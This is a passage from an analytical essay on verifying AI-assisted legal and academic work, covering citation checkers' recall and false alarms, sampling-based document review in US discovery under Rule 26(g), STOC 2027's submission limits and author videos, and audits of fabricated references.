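Suppose a court receives 1,000 briefs with 30 citations each, and 1% of those 30,000 citations, or 300, misrepresent their source. The table combines each model's recall for misrepresented sources in LePhantomCite with its false-alarm rate on briefs in Verma's test. The Claude column uses Opus 4.8 for recall and Opus 4.6 for false alarms. Reading time is five minutes per citation, as in the earlier examples.

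| | GPT-5 | Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| False-alarm rate | 14.4% | 5.4% |
| Errors caught | 250 | 199 |
| Errors missed | 50 | 101 |
| Correct citations flagged | 4,277 | 1,604 |
| Hours to read everything flagged | 377 | 150 |

Only one in 18 citations that GPT-5 flags is actually wrong, because correct citations are so much more common than bad ones. Even a checker that judged 97% of each kind correctly would flag 891 correct citations while catching 291 bad ones.

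The software still saves a lot of reading. Checking all 30,000 citations by hand would take 2,500 hours. When GPT-5 flags citations for review, a person does 15% of that work and sees 83% of the errors. With Claude, the person does 6% of the work and sees 66% of the errors. Errors are also more common among the flagged citations than in the full set, which should help the person checking, since the visual search experiments found that people miss targets more often when they are rare.

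These savings depend on the checker being given the right page, as in Verma's test. If GPT-5 had to find the opinions itself and raised false alarms as often as it did in LePhantomCite, it would flag about 11,000 correct citations, and the reading would take about 940 hours. None of these tests includes the strongest models of late 2026, which may well do better.

The benefit also depends on who uses the checker. A court clerk with no time to read any of the cases could use it to catch 250 errors that nobody would otherwise have caught. From January, lawyers in the Tenth Circuit must have a human verify every citation, so they can use a checker to decide which citations to examine most closely, but they can't skip any.

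### Screening at the courthouse

Judges have good reason to want software that checks citations. Slomanson (2026), in *Courts ordered to police AI without a budget*, writes that emerging rules are pushing California's judges to verify authorities more aggressively with limited resources. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* describes a Texas brief in which the only real case was one opposing counsel had supplied. A citation lookup would have exposed that brief on the day it was filed.

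Liu and colleagues suggest that courts screen citations when a filing arrives, or before. They point to a related project in which Stanford and Los Angeles County introduced AI tools that look for defects in default judgments. Default judgments are a sensible place to start because nobody on the other side checks the claim, as the debt-collection lawsuits showed. They describe citation screening only as a proposal, so it is too early to judge how well it would work in a busy court.

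Companies already sell screening software to courts. eCourtDate's *AI Detection* records the AI disclosures and certificates that judges require and checks filings for signs of AI use. The company acknowledges that detection can be wrong, especially about writing by people whose first language is not English. It says the software never rejects a filing and that a person reviews every flag. But whether a lawyer used AI is a poor indicator of whether the citations are right. The software could flag a lawyer who drafted with AI but read every case, and might not flag a careless lawyer who wrote without it.

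A court also could not safely use a support check to reject filings automatically. At GPT-5's false-alarm rate, a brief with 30 correct citations would get about four false flags on average. If the false alarms fell at random, 99% of such briefs would get at least one, compared with 81% at Claude's lower rate.

Lookups are more promising because the filer can resolve the false alarms. The court's filing system could list the citations it cannot match and ask the filer for a copy of each case. A typical 30-citation brief would require copies of about three cases, which is little work for someone who has read them. The system should require a copy or link from a recognized database, since the lawyers in Mata responded to a similar request with text that ChatGPT had written.

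### Bad briefs with good citations

A brief can have 30 accurate citations and still harm the client. Hicks describes a test by Harvey, a legal AI company, in which models wrote briefs using real cases and court records. Even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that a court had since set aside.

A citator can find decisions that no longer stand, but no database can identify a needless concession, because whether one is needed depends on the client's aims and the rest of the case. Software could compare a brief with earlier filings and list the arguments that are missing. Lawyers often drop weak arguments deliberately, however, so someone who knows the case would have to review the list.

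Lawyers are unlikely to be sanctioned for these errors. An opponent gains from a needless concession and has no reason to report it, and the judge may never know that a better argument existed. A client who never notices the mistake can't bring a malpractice claim over it. As models stop inventing cases, errors like these may account for a larger share of the harm.

Harvey's wider benchmark contains 1,749 public tasks in which an agent works through a client's files and produces a memo, a marked-up contract or a court filing. The highest score in Mercor's *Harvey LAB* is 27.4%. An agent fails a task if it misses a single requirement, so much of the failed work may still be useful. But a lawyer who signs such work has to find the requirement that the agent missed.

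### What suppliers promise

Lawyers who file fabricated citations often say they trusted the supplier of their software. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* compares old and current versions of suppliers' web pages. In 2024, LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked legal citations. On the same page, it now describes them as "trustworthy". One lawyer quoted the original promise to a court in his defence and was fined $3,500.

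Steven Feldman, the lawyer in Flycatcher, used two products whose suppliers had made similar claims. Casetext said that its assistant did not make up facts. Thomson Reuters, which bought the company in 2023, later spoke of reducing hallucinations and told users to verify everything. Until mid-2024, vLex said its sources ensured that its tool referred only to real cases. It then adopted the slogan "trust but verify". By contrast, LLRX found little evidence that another supplier, Harvey, had ever promised output free of hallucinations.

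LexisNexis originally promised only that every linked citation would be free of hallucinations, and said it was not promising perfection. A working link shows that the case exists, but the case may still not support the argument. According to Demir, a federal court in October 2026 reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

Independent figures on these products go out of date quickly. Stanford researchers found in 2024 that commercial legal research tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. People still cite that result, but LLRX calls it outdated because the tools have improved a great deal since.

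Suppliers can measure how often their tools fail better than any single lawyer can. In Shavell's analysis, the party that knows most about a risk should have the incentive to control it, but courts punish the lawyer who signs. Suppliers could at least publish their recall and false-alarm rates for each of the five kinds of error. Demir similarly asks that evaluations report how often a tool cites an authority when none applies and how often it declines to answer when one does apply.

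### Checkers that share the drafter's mistakes

The risk of shared blind spots, which Catalini and colleagues warned about, is smallest for non-existent cases, provided that the checker looks cases up in a database such as CourtListener, whose index does not depend on what a language model has learned.

The problem is more serious for misrepresented sources. A drafting model may choose a case because it is on the right topic, and Verma found that checking models approve citations for the same reason, so the checking model can repeat the drafting model's mistake.

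Demir's multiple-choice test of what cited cases had decided also shows how often two models can give the same wrong answer. On one question, the right answer was "none of these", but all six conventional language models picked the same wrong option. Demir also tested four "decision models", which are built on language models but return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Three of the four got that question right.

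Demir then tried accepting an answer from Gemini 3.8 Flash only when a decision model from Perplexity chose the same one. This cut wrong citations from 18.4% of the questions to 9.4%. The Perplexity model was wrong on about 26% of the questions, so if the two models had made their mistakes independently, both would have been wrong on fewer than 5%. The mistakes overlap partly because questions with no right option are hard for every model.

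A second opinion of this kind adds only about 1% to the computing cost, but it creates more work for people. The pair sent 12.7% of the questions to a human reviewer even though the right answer was on the list, compared with 3.0% for Gemini alone.

A checker bought from a different company may still make the same mistakes as the drafting model. Demir trained a small open model on the probabilities produced by a larger decision model, so that a law firm could run it on its own computers without sending client documents elsewhere. The small model was as accurate as the larger one but also repeated its mistakes. A firm can test for shared mistakes by planting errors and counting how many both its drafting model and its checking model miss.

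## Sampling instead of reading: document review in lawsuits

In large US lawsuits, lawyers routinely vouch for searches of millions of documents, even though nobody has read them all. Software sorts the documents, and the lawyers read random samples to estimate how many relevant ones it missed. Courts have accepted this method since 2012, well before ChatGPT, and it is probably the most mature form of engineered oversight in legal practice.

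### What a lawyer signs when handing over documents

Before a civil trial, each side can demand documents from the other in a stage called discovery. Under Federal Rule 26, a party must hand over what is relevant to a claim or defence, except for privileged material such as confidential advice from its lawyers. The demand must also be proportional, so a judge weighs the cost of a search against what it is likely to add and how much is at stake.

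Rule 11 does not cover discovery, but Rule 26(g) has a similar signature requirement. A lawyer who signs a discovery response certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that the response follows the rules, has no improper purpose and is not unreasonable. If the certification breaks the rule without substantial justification, the judge must impose a sanction.

Courts enforce this. Carlton Fields' *The Role of Rule 26(g) in E-Discovery* describes the Branhaven case, in which a plaintiff's lawyer signed a response offering to produce documents before the plaintiff had access to its email servers. The court made the lawyer and the client jointly liable for the other side's extra costs and legal fees. EDRM's *Fed.R.Civ.P. 26(g) Was Violated by Permitting Client Searches With Minimal Oversight by Counsel* covers a lawsuit by a Mr. Grullon in which the defence lawyers let their clients decide what was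 relevant. The court held that lawyers must monitor such a search.

### How courts came to accept machine review

In Da Silva Moore, five women sued the advertising group Publicis and its public relations subsidiary, MSL, for sex discrimination. MSL had about three million emails to search and wanted to use predictive coding, in which lawyers label some documents as relevant or irrelevant and software learns from them how to label the rest. The plaintiffs accepted the technique but objected to how MSL planned to use it. Peck (2012), in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe et al*, approved most of the plan, in what appears to be the first ruling to accept such software.

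Andrew Peck, the magistrate judge, thought the alternatives were worse. MSL estimated that review cost $5 per document, so reading everything would have cost about $15 million. Lawyers usually avoided that expense by searching for keywords, but Peck cited a 1985 experiment in which experienced searchers searched 40,000 documents about a train accident. They believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but on average they had found only 20%.

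The plaintiffs objected that Rule 26(g) required MSL's lawyers to certify that their production was "complete." Peck replied that the word applies only to initial disclosures, which cover the evidence a party may use for its own case, and that nobody could honestly certify a search of three million emails as complete. The Grullon court quoted the word as if it covered every response, but Peck's reading fits the text better. Under his reading, a lawyer certifies that the search was reasonable and can do so without having read every document.

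Three years later, in *Rio Tinto PLC v. Vale, S.A. et al*, a dispute between two mining companies, Peck (2015) called it "black letter law" that courts will let a party use such software on its own documents. He also warned against holding the software to a higher standard than keywords or human reviewers, because parties would avoid it if the legal fight over its use cost more than the software saved.

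Language models changed the first step of the process because they can follow written instructions without labelled examples. *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (January 2026), from the law firm Winston Taylor, found no ruling that it is reasonable to let generative AI decide which documents are relevant, and expected cautious clients to wait for one.

On 30 June, in the antitrust suit Schulte v. LinkedIn, Judge Laurel Beeler treated a generative AI tool like the older document-review software. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR*, LinkedIn planned to filter 19 people's files with 25 search strings. Relativity aiR, which runs on OpenAI's models, would then make the final relevance decisions on 204,444 documents, while people checked samples from each category. In *Court greenlights generative AI for document review*, Peck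 (2026), by then a lawyer in private practice, described the ruling as the first federal decision to accept generative AI in that role. It is a fairly weak precedent because the plaintiffs never challenged the AI's role and the order does not bind other courts. A British tribunal had been more cautious in December 2025, accepting AI where it assists human review under rigorous checks.

The financial incentive to use generative AI for document review is strong. In a survey that ran until late November, 23 respondents priced review both by generative AI and by lawyers working on site, and 18 of them put AI in a lower price band per document (Robinson, 2026, *Summer 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey*).

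### Whether software finds as much as people do

Peck relied partly on a 2011 paper by Grossman and Cormack. *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery* analysed data from a 2009 exercise at the Text Retrieval Conference, where teams searched a large collection of emails for material on set topics. Two teams that combined software with human judgment got better results than the exercise's official assessors would have got by reading the entire collection. On average, people on those teams read only 1.9% of the documents. These results come from only two skilled teams, and Grossman and Cormack warned that not all such reviews are equally good.

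The newest comparison appeared to strongly favor generative AI. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* describes two reviews that the law firm Redgrave ran on the same 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry. Relativity aiR, the generative AI tool, found 88% of the relevant documents, while a team of 24 people using Relativity's older predictive coding software found 64%.

In *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, Cormack and Grossman (2026) reanalysed the data and concluded that the two figures measured different things. In the older process, junior lawyers read the documents the software selected and could reject them, but nobody filtered aiR's selections. When Cormack and Grossman gave both tools the same task, most of aiR's advantage disappeared.

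| Who makes the final decision | Recall with the older software | Recall with aiR |
|---|---|---|
| Junior lawyers | 64% | 59.5% |
| The software | 97.2% | 88% |

The 97.2% is less impressive than it looks because the older software had selected about three-quarters of the whole collection. The top row matters more, since the junior lawyers rejected 34% of the documents a senior expert considered relevant. Recall after their review therefore couldn't be much above 66% with any software. Adding a human reviewer lowered recall with both tools but also removed many irrelevant documents.

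The evidence is still limited. The expert found only 73 relevant documents in a random sample of 1,000, so the 95% confidence interval for aiR's recall runs from 78% to 94%. The test also covered a single case on a heavily publicised subject. Cormack and Grossman have a stake in the outcome too, since they report that a cheaper classifier of their own design did about as well as aiR after training on 2,000 labelled documents. But *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) reports a similar result from academic research, where two human workflows and two runs of GPT-5.4 all found 82% to 83% of the eligible studies. The evidence is enough to say that software can match ordinary human review, which is the standard Peck set.

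### From instructions to disclosure

Before the classifier runs, the party with the documents often narrows the collection by keyword or date. The Rio Tinto parties agreed on a protocol that required whoever did this to disclose the criteria and read a random sample of the documents they had removed.

Next, lawyers train or instruct the classifier. In Da Silva Moore, senior lawyers labelled a random sample of 2,399 emails and several thousand more from keyword searches. They then planned seven rounds of corrections, with at least 500 documents in each. With a language model, lawyers write a description of what counts as relevant, compare the model's answers with documents that people have labelled, and revise the description. In either case, it helps to keep a labelled sample, called a control set, that they don't use to train or instruct the software. Otherwise, the lawyers may only be measuring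 how well the software classifies documents they have already used to improve it.

Predictive coding gives each document a score, often from 0 to 100, and the lawyers choose a cut-off. A lower cut-off finds more relevant documents but also more irrelevant ones. MSL wanted to stop at the 40,000 highest-scoring emails, and Peck refused because nobody yet knew how many relevant emails ranked below that. A language model may offer fewer cut-offs to choose from. In the Redgrave test, aiR sorted documents into a few categories, and Cormack and Grossman found only two workable cut-offs. The lawyers reached 88% recall by including documents that aiR had marked as marginal or had failed to process.

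The lawyers then read a random sample of the discarded documents. The Rio Tinto protocol gives a formula for its size:

*n* = *X*²*NP*(1 − *P*) / [*E*²(*N* − 1) + *X*²*P*(1 − *P*)],

where *N* is the number of documents, *P* the expected share of relevant ones, *E* the margin of error, and *X* a constant that equals 1.96 for 95% confidence. Lawyers who cannot estimate *P* use 0.5, which gives the largest sample. For a million documents and a margin of two percentage points, *n* is 2,395. For three million it is 2,399, the number in Da Silva Moore. Tripling the collection adds only four documents to the sample, and this is the main reason that sampling can keep up with volume when reading cannot.

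Finally, the party discloses what it did. Under the Rio Tinto protocol, each side had to report the size of the final sample, the number of relevant documents in it and the recall this implied. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) describes a stricter agreement in James v. Cerebras, a California case. The parties must disclose every prompt they give the AI and report any later change to a prompt within three business days.

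These records also protect the lawyer who signs. ComplexDiscovery argues that when no human reads most of the documents, the "reasonable inquiry" behind a Rule 26(g) signature consists of the prompts, the sampling and the validation records. A lawyer who cannot explain them will have trouble defending the certification.

### Estimating what the search missed

Suppose the software discards 900,000 documents, and the lawyers read a random sample of 1,500 and find 6 relevant ones. The share of discarded documents that are relevant, known as elusion, is then about 6/1,500, or 0.4%. Applied to all 900,000, that means about 3,600 missed documents. If the search found 20,000 relevant documents,

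recall = 20,000 / (20,000 + 3,600) ≈ 85%.

Six is a small number, however, and another random sample could easily have contained three or ten. The standard exact method gives these 95% confidence limits:

| | Favourable limit | Best estimate | Unfavourable limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elusion | 0.15% | 0.4% | 0.87% |
| Relevant documents missed | 1,300 | 3,600 | 7,800 |
| Recall | 94% | 85% | 72% |

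A lawyer who reports only the 85% recall estimate is hiding a lot of uncertainty. Reading four times as many documents roughly halves that uncertainty. If a sample of 6,000 contained 24 relevant documents, the interval for recall would run from 79% to 90%. At MSL's $5 per document, the larger sample would cost $30,000 instead of $7,500. Reading everything the software discarded would cost $4.5 million.

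The confidence interval covers only the random error from sampling. It assumes that the reviewer recognizes every relevant document in the sample. If the reviewer misses a third of them, as the junior lawyers in the Redgrave test did by the expert's standard, then finding 6 implies that the sample contains about 9, and estimated recall falls to 79%.

Filtering by keyword first can also distort the result, because a sample of what the classifier discarded leaves out everything the keywords had already removed. If the keywords keep 80% of the relevant documents and the classifier finds 85% of those, the whole process finds only 68%.

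Repeated testing is another weakness. Rio Tinto planned to retrain its software and sample again whenever a sample contained too many relevant documents. That is sensible, but each new sample is another chance to pass by luck. Suppose a review passes if a sample of 1,500 documents contains 6 or fewer relevant ones, and true elusion is 0.8%, twice the target. The review would pass about 5% of the time with one sample. If it could take up to three samples and the retraining achieved nothing, it would pass about 13% of the time. The other side should therefore see the failed samples as well as the one that passed.

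### Who decides how many misses are acceptable

No federal rule sets a minimum recall. The plaintiffs in Da Silva Moore wanted to know in advance how many relevant documents the final sample could contain, and accused Peck of "kicking the can down the road" when he would not say. Peck answered that it depended on what turned up, because several documents that repeated known facts might not matter, while one highly damaging email could be a reason to retrain the software. This is a good argument against relying on recall alone, since recall counts both kinds of document equally.

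The parties may disagree about whether to report recall or elusion, as they did in Tremblay v. OpenAI, a 2024 case summarized by the law firm Sidley. The plaintiffs also wanted 98% confidence with a margin of error of two points, while OpenAI proposed 95% with a margin of five. By the formula above, the plaintiffs' proposal would require reading about 3,400 documents and OpenAI's about 380. Judge Robert Illman imposed neither standard, but ordered each side to disclose how it validated its search and what end-to-end recall it achieved, counting any relevant documents the keywords missed.

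Recall was the right choice, because when relevant documents are rare, elusion can look excellent even if the software misses many of them. In Cerebras, the parties agreed that elusion should not exceed 3%. In the example, that limit would allow 27,000 missed documents and a recall of 43%. Software that discarded the entire collection would also meet the limit, because only 2.6% of the documents are relevant.

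Parties who have not agreed on disclosure in advance may learn very little about their opponent's review. The plaintiffs in Schulte asked for LinkedIn's elusion estimates, its error rate and the number of people checking the AI, but Beeler refused. Toal, Chepiga and Gotler (2026) explain in *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* that a party must point to a specific deficiency in what it received before it can investigate its opponent's search. ACEDS's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) notes that the parties had settled their protocol in 2023, before they were thinking about AI review, and that it required them to disclose only that they were using such software.

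Beeler's approach prevents expensive arguments about method, but it disadvantages the side that receives the documents. A missing email is hard to notice, and only the party that holds the discarded documents can measure elusion. That party also saves money by accepting lower recall, while its opponent loses evidence. After-the-fact sanctions have the same weakness because they also depend on somebody noticing the fault.

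The parties could reasonably compromise by agreeing at the start on the measure, the sample size and what they will disclose, and arguing about the acceptable recall once they have the results. This would not end every dispute. The Rio Tinto parties had a detailed protocol, but four months after approving it, Peck had to appoint Maura Grossman, the researcher whose work he had cited, as a special master for issues about the software.

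### Why a sample cannot clear a set of citations

Suppose a law firm files 250 briefs with 40 citations each, 10,000 in all. It checks a random sample of 300 citations and finds no errors. If a share *p* of all the citations were bad, the chance of drawing 300 good ones would be about (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. The firm can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the citations are bad, a limit commonly estimated by dividing three by the sample size. But 1% of 10,000 is 100 bad citations, and if each were in a different brief, 100 of the 250 briefs would contain one.

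A larger sample lowers the limit, but no affordable sample brings it to zero. If exactly one citation is fabricated, the firm has to check 9,500 of the 10,000 to have a 95% chance of finding it. A sample can also miss errors concentrated in one brief. If one of the briefs contained 14 non-existent cases, as Steven Feldman's did, a sample of 300 would miss all 14 about 65% of the time.

For document review, an upper limit of this kind is often good enough. The missed emails may repeat information found in others, and Rule 26(g) requires a reasonable search. In a brief, however, a single fabricated citation can lead to a sanction, and the accuracy of the other 249 doesn't help the lawyer who signed the brief. Under the Tenth Circuit's new rule, a lawyer could not truthfully certify a brief after checking only a sample of citations.

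Relevance is also partly a matter of opinion. In earlier research that Cormack and Grossman cite, a state archivist judged the same documents twice, and the two sets of choices overlapped by 60% to 81%. No review can have an error rate of zero if the expert who defines the errors changes their mind. A court can reasonably demand that every cited case exist, because that is a question of fact. Deciding whether a case supports an argument takes more judgment, but somebody still has to read the case to do it.

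Checking every citation also takes much less work than reading every discarded email. Lawyers sample the emails because reading all 900,000 would cost too much. Software can look up all 10,000 citations in a database, leaving people to resolve the ones it cannot match. Reading every cited passage, a normal part of writing a brief, would take 833 hours at five minutes each, or 3 hours and 20 minutes per brief.

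Sampling is still useful for testing whether a firm's checks work. After its lawyers have verified all 10,000 citations, the firm could have someone else recheck 300 of them at random. If 6 misrepresented their source, the best estimate for the full set would be 200, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 70 to 430. The firm would then know that its checking needed to improve, but not which of the other 9,700 citations were wrong.

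## Limiting volume and testing understanding: the STOC 2027 conference

Rechecking a random sample shows a firm how well its checks work, but doesn't reduce the amount of work to check. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is trying to limit how much it has to check. For its 2027 meeting, it limits how many papers each author can submit and requires an author of each paper to explain it on video.

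### Correct proofs that nobody understands

STOC selects the best new papers in its field and lets researchers learn about them from their authors. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the 99 researchers on STOC's program committee write that AI has made it much easier to solve an important open problem without understanding the problem, the field or the reasons for studying it. They expect too many submissions to discuss properly, more mediocre papers from people who don't know the conference's standards, and talks by speakers who cannot answer basic questions about their own results.

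Besides errors, there is the worry that people may not understand AI-generated work. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 AI-generated mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions. Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, had certified that proof. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently hardly any of the proofs had yet been understood by a human. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who has worked on the conjecture for years, found the Unique Games paper impossible to read without AI help.

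Other researchers can rely on a theorem that a computer has checked. But they will find it harder to learn from the method if the author cannot explain it, and explaining the work is part of accountability.

### The 2027 rules

The committee voted for its rules after long debate and describes them as experiments.

STOC's *Call for Papers* limits each author to five submissions to keep the total low enough for real discussion, though authors can ask the committee's chair for an exception. It also requires every listed author to be human and holds authors fully responsible for the contents of their papers.

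Reviewers can see the authors' names because the committee wants people to stand behind their work, and because names make it easier to find reviewers without a conflict of interest. The organisers post every submission publicly to encourage authors to send in complete papers rather than drafts rushed to meet the deadline. Public posting also lets reviewers put papers into an AI model without breaching confidentiality. Authors and reviewers may both use AI, but the committee expects them to disclose how.

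The video must last about 20 to 30 minutes and show at least one author presenting. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* set a deadline of 16 November 2026, two weeks after the papers were due, and treat a paper without a video as withdrawn. AI can help with the slides and editing, but a human author has to give the talk. Only reviewers and committee members see the video, and they don't have to watch it. But they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. That is a surprisingly strong power, given that the committee says the paper is the main thing under evaluation.

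### Why submissions doubled anyway

STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years. The public list it posted in early November shows 1,665, slightly more than the 1,200 to 1,600 the committee had thought reasonable to expect. If each paper gets three reviews, the average committee member is responsible for about 50 reviews, compared with 24 for a committee of the same size in earlier years.

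Nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without the rules, so the increase does not show that the rules failed. Submissions rose by 50% at SODA and 66% at ITCS, two other theory conferences, but their deadlines came earlier in a year when AI was improving quickly. Submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, rose from 20,000 to 60,000.

The increase does show that a limit on each author cannot hold down total submissions when new authors arrive. If 400 people each submit two papers of their own, the conference gets 800. If AI enables another 400 people to do the same, the conference gets 1,600, and nobody has come near the limit of five. The cap on total reviewing effort that *Flow-by-Flow* proposed would keep the workload fixed, but the conference would have to decide whose papers to leave out before anyone had read them.

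The limit may still have stopped some people from submitting more papers. One author appears on five consecutive papers near the top of the list. If a count from the list showed many authors with exactly five papers and few with four, that would suggest the limit had an effect. The list predates the video deadline, so the number of papers that dropped out afterwards would be the best early evidence of whether the video requirement deters people.

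### Three papers per job candidate

Researchers have a reason to write as many papers as they can as long as universities reward them for it. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, repeats a saying that deans can't read but can count, and adds that computer scientists too often count papers as well. A group of theory faculty has asked hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, chosen by the candidate, plus any number of earlier ones. The group also wants departments to test more thoroughly whether candidates understand those works, for example with a blackboard talk or a more mathematical interview.

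The three-paper limit reduces the reward for volume but doesn't remove it. If one paper in ten is outstanding, a candidate who writes three has a 27% chance of producing at least one outstanding paper, while a candidate who writes 30 with AI has a 96% chance and can leave the weak ones off the application. The interview is therefore the more important half of the proposal, because the second candidate would still have to explain the papers submitted.

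The other evidence about a candidate is getting worse. Theory papers list their authors alphabetically, so the author list does not show who did what. Fortnow expects people to word their AI disclosures carefully, perhaps misleadingly, once jobs depend on them. He also notes that many recommendation letters now seem to be AI-generated. An AI interviewer could question every applicant about their research, though Fortnow suspects that departments would be uneasy about it.

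A limit also helps only if readers use the time it saves. When Fortnow chaired a department, candidates had to upload a single paper, and he is not sure that someone always read it. Mathematicians met at Harvard in October to discuss similar changes to reviewing and hiring. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) acknowledges that many of these changes may add to the burden on faculty, at least temporarily.

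### How many fabricated references get through

Nobody can easily measure how many authors don't understand their own papers. Fabricated references are easier to count, because anyone can look up whether a cited title exists, and their number gives some idea of how much published work nobody has checked.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, extracted 111 million references from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host preprints (papers posted before peer review), and PubMed Central, which holds published biomedical articles. They searched for each title in two large databases and found 95.1% of them. They then used a language model to remove references to non-academic material and repair badly extracted titles. This left 1.54% unmatched, which they looked up on Google Scholar. Some genuine references fail every search, so they treated the failure rate from before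 ChatGPT as normal and counted only the excess as fabricated.

By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% on PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. Zhao and colleagues estimated 146,932 fabricated references for 2025, assuming the trends continued to the end of the year. They call this estimate conservative because their method tolerates misspelled titles and does not count any other kind of error.

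Maxim Topaz's team, whose biomedical audit was discussed earlier, looked for individual fake references instead. That audit, published in The Lancet, covered references in PubMed Central that carry a PubMed identifier, a number that leads to a real record, according to HealthDay's *Audit Study Reveals Fabricated References Used in Number of Medical Papers* (2026). A second audit, published in PNAS, covered the physical sciences, engineering and computer science. The team compared cited titles with database records for references carrying a DOI, the standard identifier for academic papers, according to *Cytują badania, których nie ma. Skala problemu poraża*, an article on the Polish technology site Spider's Web. Two experts then examined 400 of the suspect references and confirmed 85.8% as fabricated.

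| | Zhao and colleagues | Lancet audit | PNAS audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2.5 million | 2.47 million | 500,000 |
| References checked | 111 million | 97.1 million | 21.6 million |
| Period | 2020 to August 2025 | January 2023 to February 2026 | January 2023 to March 2026 |
| Fabricated or suspect references | 146,932 in 2025 (estimate) | 4,046 in 2,810 papers | 1,135 in 619 papers |
| Share of papers affected in 2023 | Not comparable | 1 in 2,828 | 1 in 1,600 |
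| Share of papers affected in early 2026 | Not covered | 1 in 277 | 1 in 435 |

All three audits found a steep rise in fabricated references, but their estimates of the level differ enormously. For PubMed Central, Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 fabricated references in August 2025 alone, twice as many as Topaz's team found there in just over three years. The most likely reason is that an invented paper usually has no identifier, so the Lancet audit left out many of the references most likely to be fake. The larger estimate would be too high if authors had also begun citing more genuine material that the databases don't list, but it is probably closer to the truth.

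Reviewers miss most of these references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the fabricated references sent to arXiv get past its moderators, who do not systematically audit reference lists. Among bioRxiv preprints that later appeared in journals, 85.3% of the fabricated references remained in the published version. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that at least 53 of the 5,290 papers accepted for NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, contained fabricated citations, although three to five experts had reviewed each paper. In *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe found nearly 300 papers with fabricated citations at three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference.

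Topaz became interested in the subject after an AI tool inserted a fake citation while polishing one of his papers. The citation passed several layers of peer review before an editor caught it, according to CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*.

A limit of five papers would not affect most of the people responsible for fabricated references. On arXiv, senior authors whose papers had such references had published 62% less before 2023 than comparable authors. Many were newcomers, and small teams had higher rates of fabrication than large ones. By 2025 the senior authors had largely caught up in output. The least experienced researchers are therefore producing papers much faster than before, but few are likely to submit six to one conference.

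### Penalties for authors

The Decoder reports that arXiv now threatens authors with a one-year ban if they submit unchecked AI output, including hallucinated references. For a researcher in a fast-moving field, a year without arXiv is a serious loss. The Lancet will reject a manuscript with inappropriate hallucinated references even if the acceptance process has already begun. Sabine Kleinert, one of its senior editors, described the policy to a Chinese newspaper (林, 2026, *追问“幽灵文献” 对话《柳叶刀》副主编*) and added that if the problem is widespread, the journal may contact the authors' institution to recommend better training.

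Authors rarely face consequences after a paper is published. When Topaz's team finished the Lancet audit, publishers had not responded to 98.4% of the 2,810 affected papers. Publishers had retracted two of the 619 papers in the PNAS audit. Even a severe penalty deters few people when it is this unlikely, as the court record also suggests. Publishers have been slow partly because a retraction requires an investigation, while an editor can send back an unpublished manuscript without one.

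Topaz's team therefore recommends automatic reference checks before peer review. A database lookup like the one courts could use would catch most non-existent titles, but it may become less reliable. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries for papers that do not exist, created because other papers had cited them.

### Who loses from the rules

The five-paper limit most affects people with many co-authors. A professor with eight students might have to choose which five can submit a joint paper, and a paper with ten authors is ineligible if any of them has already reached the limit. The group could still submit it by leaving that person's name off, but this would defeat the purpose of having named people answer for the work. Exceptions would help large collaborations if the chair grants them on clear grounds.

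CVPR, a large computer vision conference, lets each author submit up to 25 papers. Its *2027 Author Guidelines* also limit each author to one paper that has no qualified reviewer among its authors. Qualifying generally requires having had a paper accepted at a recognised conference. This rule ties the number of submissions to the supply of people who can check them, and it applies to the inexperienced authors whom a flat limit misses. But it also restricts careful newcomers and gives them a reason to add an established researcher as a coauthor who contributed little.

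Watching all 1,665 videos once would take about 700 hours, or seven hours for each committee member, which is presumably why watching is optional. Authors need a few hours to prepare a video, which is little after months of research but a lot after an afternoon of prompting, so the requirement adds the most relative work to the papers the committee is worried about. Authors who are nervous on camera or speaking a second language may do badly for reasons unrelated to the mathematics, which is a real danger because a paper can be rejected for its talk.

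Authors can also rehearse. The committee wanted them to study an AI-generated proof until they could explain it, but they could read out an AI-written script instead, and a recording may not reveal the difference. At a Stanford symposium, the mathematician Terence Tao suggested a better test, which is whether someone can give a talk about a proof "and take questions" (The Stanford Daily's *Stanford symposium brings together Fields medalists and AI researchers* (2026)). STOC could question authors by video call if their papers are leading candidates. Ten minutes for each of 300 papers would take 50 hours, far less than watching every recording.

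Public submission exposes weak drafts, as the committee intends. It also lets outsiders work out which papers the conference rejected, and a rival with a good AI model could improve on a result within days. Many careful authors will accept those risks, since they already post their work on arXiv. A student with a promising but unfinished idea has more to lose and may reasonably wait a year to submit.

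### Whether courts could limit filings

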